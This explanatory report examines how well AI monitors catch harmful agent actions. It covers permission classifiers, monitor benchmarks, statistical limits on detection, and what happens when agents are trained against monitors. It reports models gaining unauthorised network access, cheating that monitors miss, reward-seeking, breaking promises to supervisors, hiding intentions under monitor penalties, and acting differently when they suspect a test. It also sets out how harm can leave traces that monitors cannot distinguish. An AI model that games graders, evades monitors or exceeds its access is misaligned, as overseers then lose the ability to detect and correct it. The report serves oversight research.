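Most Claude Code users do not review permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers received a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

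In the published counts, auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would therefore have reduced the misses only to 110, and a person would have had to be asked about every action. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, so they may have been unusually careless. Even so, the first worked example's assumption that a reviewer stops 80% of flagged harmful actions looks optimistic.

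Auto mode does much worse when it is unclear what the user has permitted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the agent took 253 actions. The system missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). The classifier reviewed 160 of the actions and missed 70% of the unauthorised ones among them. By these figures, 51 of the 115 misses were actions that the protocol let through without sending them to the classifier. BestHub notes that the 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An operator whose users often give vague instructions could expect a miss rate between the two.

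### A benchmark for monitors

The figures for auto mode describe one product. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared 22 language models as monitors on the same 3,010 cases. The cases come in pairs, with one harmful and one harmless response to the same request, so a monitor cannot score well by treating certain topics as suspicious. They fall into three categories:

- 1,172 violations of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code
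- 962 cases in which a hint or social pressure led a model to a wrong answer
- 876 cases of *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task

Error rates varied widely between models. Most models with a lower miss rate had a higher false-alarm rate, and models with openly available weights missed considerably more misbehaviour than proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples. It became better at detecting the kinds of misbehaviour that resembled its training data, but did not reliably improve on unfamiliar kinds. Retraining a monitor on its known misses may therefore do little to reduce its other misses.

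For the second category, the benchmark includes only cases in which the model had answered correctly without the hint. For specification gaming, it includes only cases on which two experts agreed. These filters make the labels trustworthy, but they remove the borderline cases, which are likely to be the hardest for a monitor. Half of the benchmark's cases are harmful, so if a monitor had a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 99% of its alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than 1% in the worked example.

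### What the log allows

Sometimes a harmful action and a harmless one leave the same record in the log, or *trace*, so no monitor can tell them apart. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses a standard result from statistics to calculate how much this limits monitoring.

Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from harmless runs and P₁ the distribution from harmful ones. The *total variation distance* between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the harmful traces that a monitor flags and the harmless ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. For every monitor that reads one trace,

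balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁).

If the monitor flags the set of traces F, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½·[P₁(F) − P₀(F)]. The difference in brackets is at most TV by definition, so the balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½·TV.

Suppose an agent deletes files, which is harmful if they belong to someone else, and the log records only the folder:

| Folder | Share of harmless deletions | Share of harmful deletions |
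|---|---|---|
| Personal | 70% | 10% |
| Shared | 20% | 20% |
| Team | 10% | 70% |

The largest difference is 60 percentage points, for the team folder, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 80%. A monitor that flags every deletion in the team folder reaches this limit, because it catches 70% of the harmful deletions and passes 90% of the harmless ones. If it also flags every deletion in the shared folder, its catch rate and false-alarm rate both rise by 20 points, so its balanced accuracy stays at 80%. A more capable model would do no better with the same log. Recording who owns each file would raise TV to 1.

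The limit can also be written as

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV.

With the folder log, the two error rates add up to at least 40%. The operator's yearly promise required a miss rate of 1 in 36,000, which would be unachievable in practice. Even the personal folder contains a tenth of the harmful deletions, so the monitor would have to flag nearly everything to miss that few.

Balanced accuracy is a poor way to choose between monitors when harm is rare, because it weights both error rates equally. On the overeager cases, auto mode's first stage has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, slightly higher than the full system's 91.3%. But in the worked example, the first stage alone would raise 850 false alarms a day, compared with 40 for the full system.

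### Nine monitors below the limit

Xu tested how close real monitors come to the limit. In the test sessions, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. In the harmful sessions, that value belongs to another customer. Xu drew the values at random so that TV was known exactly.

When the leaked value was as plausible as the user's own, TV was 0, so no monitor could do better than chance, and all nine language models scored at chance. When the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, TV was 1. A 20-line program that looked up whether the value belonged to the right list then scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9%.

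Most of this shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu told the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. More capable models came no closer to the limit than weaker ones, but a sample of nine models is only large enough to show a strong relationship. The test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the current frontier, so newer monitors may need less prompting. Precise instructions help only with harms the operator can describe in advance.

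Some harms are visible only when a monitor compares two runs, for instance to see whether the answer to one customer changes when another customer's data change. Xu tried several ways of providing the comparison:

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| An instruction to imagine the second run and compare | 50.4% |
| The correct value, without a rule for comparing | 68.2% |
| A real second run and a rule for comparing | 90.0% |
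| The correct value and a rule for comparing | 100% |

Imagining a second run adds no information, so it cannot raise the limit. A real second run does add information, but it is in effect an audit and takes as many resources as one. The two runs are also hard to compare, because language models word their answers differently each time. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that compared the whole answer caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions.

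Giving a monitor more text can make it perform worse, even though the extra text can never lower the theoretical limit on its performance. Anthropic acknowledges that, without command outputs, auto mode's classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up. Yet the classifier did worse on the overeager cases when Anthropic included the outputs and the agent's messages. Anthropic suspects that shorter records are easier to read and less influenced by the agent's own account.

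### Controlling one error rate

An operator can put a proven limit on one of the two error rates by choosing the threshold statistically. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a checking model scores each step of an output, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on n safe outputs with known labels and picks the highest value for which

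n/(n + 1) · (share of them flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 safe outputs and ε = 5%, the monitor may flag at most 49 of them. The probability that a new safe output causes a false alarm is then at most 5%, averaged over the sets of labelled outputs the operator might have drawn. A stricter guarantee holds for all but a small, preset fraction of those sets, and usually needs more labelled data.

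This guarantee limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. A monitor that ignored the output and raised alarms at random 5% of the time would satisfy the guarantee while missing 95% of harmful outputs. In the folder example, the best monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags half of the deletions in the team folder and so misses 65% of the harmful ones.

In the experiments, the share of bad outputs caught depended heavily on the score the monitor used. One experiment tested monitors on wrong solutions to math problems, with the false-alarm limit set near 30%. A monitor using a model trained to check reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while one using the solving model's own confidence caught about half. In conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. The false-alarm rate stayed within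 its limit in all these cases, except for a more complicated monitor that exceeded the limit at two settings.

The operator can instead calibrate on harmful outputs, which limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. A limit of 1 in 36,000 would again require far more labelled harmful cases than the operator could collect. Both versions also require the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, so a change in the agent or its tasks can invalidate the limit even if the monitor stays the same.

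### From the test set to deployment

Before a release, developers have few real harmful actions to test a monitor on, so they mostly invent them. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate varied from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers prepared the test cases. In the worked example, those rates correspond to less than one missed harmful action a year and 84. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's auto mode with invented attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the rate on real traffic.

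Language models are unreliable judges of whether a test is sound. Two frontier models approved all 40 subject areas in an earlier version of Xu's benchmark. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have exploited this pattern without understanding the task. Xu withdrew three findings as a result.

Developers could instead record what a real agent does in a test environment, but the agent may recognise the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected this, the test would show only 4% of the harmful behaviour that the model would produce without the suspicion. The monitor's measured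 miss rate could also be wrong, because the harmful actions a wary model still takes may differ from those it would take in ordinary use.

That is the worst case, and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that Anthropic looked for signs of such an effect in the model's internal activations and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. An operator who doesn't know even the direction of the effect cannot correct a measured rate for it.

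A miss rate measured on last year's agent is more likely to be too low than too high for this year's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, which leaves a monitor less to read, and models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

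Finally, a monitor misses any harmful action it never receives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its offline monitoring, which reviews logs after the fact, to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. If a monitor receives 90% of harmful actions and misses 17% of those, about 25% of all harmful actions go undetected.

### What developers promise

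Anthropic says that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through permission requests, but that it does not eliminate risk and people should still review high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment with the paid testers supports the comparison well. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the sample excluded sessions that the safety systems had not flagged.

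Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its claims about catastrophic harm on judgements of likelihood. It calls severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use and evaluates that monitoring, but in the main claims monitor error is part of a verbal judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

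Readers can assign quite different probabilities to such words. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 2% and "somewhat likely" as 60% gets a 0.8% chance that the misalignment exists and nothing mitigates the harm. A reader who takes them as 5% and 55% gets 2.25%, nearly three times as much. Anthropic could not replace the words with auto mode's 17%, because that figure describes agents that were trying to help, and a model with hidden aims might act differently. Where no relevant measurement exists, a candid judgement is better than a number from a different setting. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

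OpenAI likewise bases its argument on several safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes defence in depth, with sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. To evaluate its internal monitors, OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic. The audits are the most promising way to estimate the miss rate in deployment, provided they include a random sample of the traffic the monitors passed.

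The case for layering safeguards is strong. Monitors often share errors, but a sandbox blocks internet connections whether or not a monitor judges the action harmful. Preventing irreversible harm requires layers that act before an action takes effect, since an offline monitor can only report the harm afterward.

Sandboxes can also fail through misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the fourth case, which happened in January and was discovered in August.

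A second layer therefore caught what the first had let through, but months late in at least one case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity. Its breadth is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence, and all four came from tests built by the same partner.

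## Training a model against its monitor

A developer can use a monitor's verdicts to train the agent as well as to block its actions. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If every flag reduces the reward, the agent does less of what the monitor flags. But the developer measured the monitor's miss rate on the agent's behaviour before this training, so that figure no longer applies.

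### From verdict to reward

Suppose a coding agent can do a task honestly, which passes the tests half the time, or cheat, which always passes. At first it cheats on 20% of tasks, and the monitor misses one kind of cheating, which makes up 5% of the total. A pass earns a reward of 1, a failed test or a flag earns 0, and the monitor never flags honest work. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

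| Training rounds | Honest work | Flagged cheating | Missed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0% | 92.8% |

The first round of training cuts cheating from 20% to 2.4%. But the cheating that the monitor misses earns twice as much reward as honest work, so the odds of cheating then double every round, and by the fifth round the agent cheats more than it did at the start. The monitor raises no flags after the first round, so its records look the same whether the agent cheats on 2.4% of tasks or 93%.

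If honest work always passed, missed cheating would have no advantage and would stay at 1.2%. Training would then permanently remove 94% of the cheating. The miss rate would still rise to 100%, as in the other case, because only missed cheating remains, so a higher miss rate after training does not by itself show more harm. An operator who already blocks every flagged action would gain little, though, because only the missed cheating took effect before training.

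### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the general theory of such loops. It covers predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model, and ℓ for the loss on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

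PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. Each new model θₜ₊₁ minimises the expected loss on D(θₜ), the data produced under the previous model θₜ. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already minimises the expected loss on the data it produces.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold and the constants in them satisfy ε < γ/β:

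- Changing the parameters by a distance δ changes the data distribution by at most ε·δ, measured by how far probability has to move on average.
- The loss is strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at least as strongly as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is dropped.

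One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Retraining with squared-error loss gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, the next values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and the sequence converges to 0.25. At that limit, when X is +1, the model forecasts heads with probability 75%, which is how often heads comes up.

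However, performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. That model forecasts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its loss is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. Its loss is lower because it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict. If heads meant that a borrower defaults, this model would cause more defaults in the high-risk group than the stable one. So neither a stable model nor one with minimal loss is necessarily good for the people affected.

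In another of the paper's examples, adapted here to monitoring, retraining never settles. The monitor predicts the probability θ that an agent will take a certain harmful action when it can. The agent refrains if θ is at least ½ and goes ahead otherwise. If θ starts at 0, the agent takes the action every time, and retraining moves θ to 1. The agent then stops, retraining moves θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Every prediction has a squared error of 1, the maximum, while a constant prediction of ½ would have an error of 0.25. The convergence condition fails because a tiny change in θ around ½ reverses the outcome.

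*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the alternating example, a monitor that predicts the average of all past outcomes starts with 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½ and ⅖, then settles near ½.

A monitor can be stable under retraining and still miss every harmful action the agent takes. Suppose the only harmful actions an agent now takes leave the same logs as harmless ones. A monitor retrained on old and new cases still flags the old kinds of harm but cannot learn to distinguish the new kinds from harmless actions, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, stable points lie close to the model with the lowest performative risk. But that risk is an average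 loss, so when harm is rare and all errors count equally, it is low even for a monitor that passes every action.

The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. An agent trained against a monitor retains what it has learned, so going back to last year's monitor would not bring back last year's miss rate. The theory is also hard to apply to neural networks, because their losses are generally not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Even when all the conditions hold, convergence takes infinitely many rounds, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice engineers stop once the updates fall below a threshold. The monitor may still be inaccurate at that point, because small updates only show that the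 loop has settled.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model heavily against an imperfect reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any output, they could track the true quality throughout, which a developer who relies on human raters cannot easily do.

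The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and let d = √KL. The fitted curves for the gold score are

- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),
- best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R(d) = d(α − βd).

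The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data, and differ between the two methods. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero. The whole gain is lost at e ≈ 2.72 times the distance of the peak under reinforcement learning, if the curve holds that far, and at twice that distance under best-of-n sampling.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from the original model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but produced no measurable gain in the gold score.

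Later work has mostly extended these results. Some newer methods train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore could not use their curves to calculate how much optimisation a dataset of a given size can support.

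A penalty based on a monitor's verdict is also a learned reward. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model when a monitor flagged its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave.

### How a model responds to its grader

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model with high scores may have learned to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These tendencies look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches the model in deployment.

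They measure the tendency in three steps:

1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each style appears.

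The second party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference might infer that users want the same thing. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and these comparisons required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. On average across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, the effect should have grown for every party.

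The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete the task only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the completion documents barely changed its behaviour. The honesty documents made it far more honest. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports, showed the same pattern. An operator can therefore see the number of harmful actions change nearly tenfold depending on what the agent has learned about its grader, even if the monitor stays the same.

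A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning may miss the reason for the model's actions. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without mentioning the grader.

The method also gave mostly sensible results on models whose aims the researchers knew. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. In two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

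It is unclear how general the trend is. It was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models may have had different amounts or kinds of reinforcement learning, but the result shows that such training does not always produce a measurable increase.

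### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how selection makes a trait more common. Let s be 1 for behaviours with the trait and 0 for others, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies a behaviour before rescaling. The trait's share T changes by

ΔT = Cov(w, s) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance. In the cheating example, the trait is cheating that the monitor misses. In the first round, the covariance is 0.0059 and the average of w is 0.41, so the trait's share grows by 1.4 percentage points, as the table shows.

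*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward depended on an action's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality, but the trait's level still followed the equation very closely. An agent's logs could become less informative in this way even if no one rewards uninformative logs. If short logs happen to attract fewer flags, a penalty for flags makes short logs more common. A trait can spread only if some behaviour displays it, but a large language model gives at least a small probability to a very wide range of behaviours.

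Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

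A rough calculation illustrates how training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that earn reward in only one. Suppose that such a habit starts out 1,000 times as common in its environment as reward-seeking, and that each training round doubles the weight of whatever earned reward. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit doubles only twice. Assuming that reward-seeking carries over fully from one environment to the next, it still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any local habit.

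Developers often vary training to remove shortcuts that work in only one setting. If the prediction is right, this variety may replace those shortcuts with a more general one. The o3 results fit the prediction but are not a test of it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run rather than runs with more and less variety.

### The case for training on monitor signals

Training can remove an agent's tendency to take a flagged action, whereas blocking the action leaves the agent just as likely to try it again. Each monitor covers only certain deployments, but a fault that training removes is also gone from the deployments that monitor doesn't cover. In the version of the cheating example where honest work always passes, training removed nearly all the cheating, and the remainder did not grow.

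The closest evidence comes from training models towards good behaviour. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

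These experiments rewarded desired traits rather than penalising flags from a monitor that would later oversee the model, so they support the argument only indirectly. A reward-seeking model could also score well on the benchmarks. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model expects a grader to reward. Applying their method before and after trait training would help show whether this has happened. They also recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment.

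### Keeping a monitor accurate

A developer can train a model against one monitor and keep a second out of training to measure the result. This check is weaker if the monitors share errors. In the earlier example, two correlated monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and about 6% get past both. If training removes every action the first monitor flags, the only harmful actions left are the 10% it missed. The second monitor misses about 60% of those, up from 10% before training, even though the model was not trained against it.

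A held-out monitor could still give a useful warning. In the cheating example, one that catches 40% of the remaining cheating would flag about 1% of tasks after the first round and 11% after the fifth, while the training monitor flagged none. But if the developer responds by running the training 20 times and keeping the version with the fewest flags from the held-out monitor, that monitor becomes part of the optimisation too. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. The optimisation pressure is lighter than in reinforcement learning, but it grows each time the developer repeats the selection.

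Another remedy is to retrain the monitor on new cases found by audits, including audits of cases it passed. After the first round of the example, 122 random audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of missed cheating, provided the auditors recognise it. The new labels may teach the monitor to detect only that kind of cheating, and further training may then favour another kind. Repeated retraining ends this cycle only if the agent's response gets smaller each time, as the convergence condition requires. Even then, the monitor may stabilise while still missing harm that leaves no trace.

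The developer can also limit the optimisation. In the example, the best time to stop is after the first round, when cheating is at its lowest. The training monitor's flags stay at zero from then on, so the developer needs audits or a held-out monitor to tell when to stop. Stopping early also gives up any skill the agent would have gained from further training. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't remove the need to choose a stopping point, since Gao and colleagues saw no measurable gain in true quality from it.

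Finally, the developer can reduce the advantage of undetected cheating by rewarding honest reports of failure. If such a report earned half the reward of a pass, honest work would earn 0.75 on average instead of 0.5, and cheating would take 11 rounds instead of five to rise back above its original 20%. But an agent could then collect half the reward by reporting failure without trying, so the developer would also have to verify effort.
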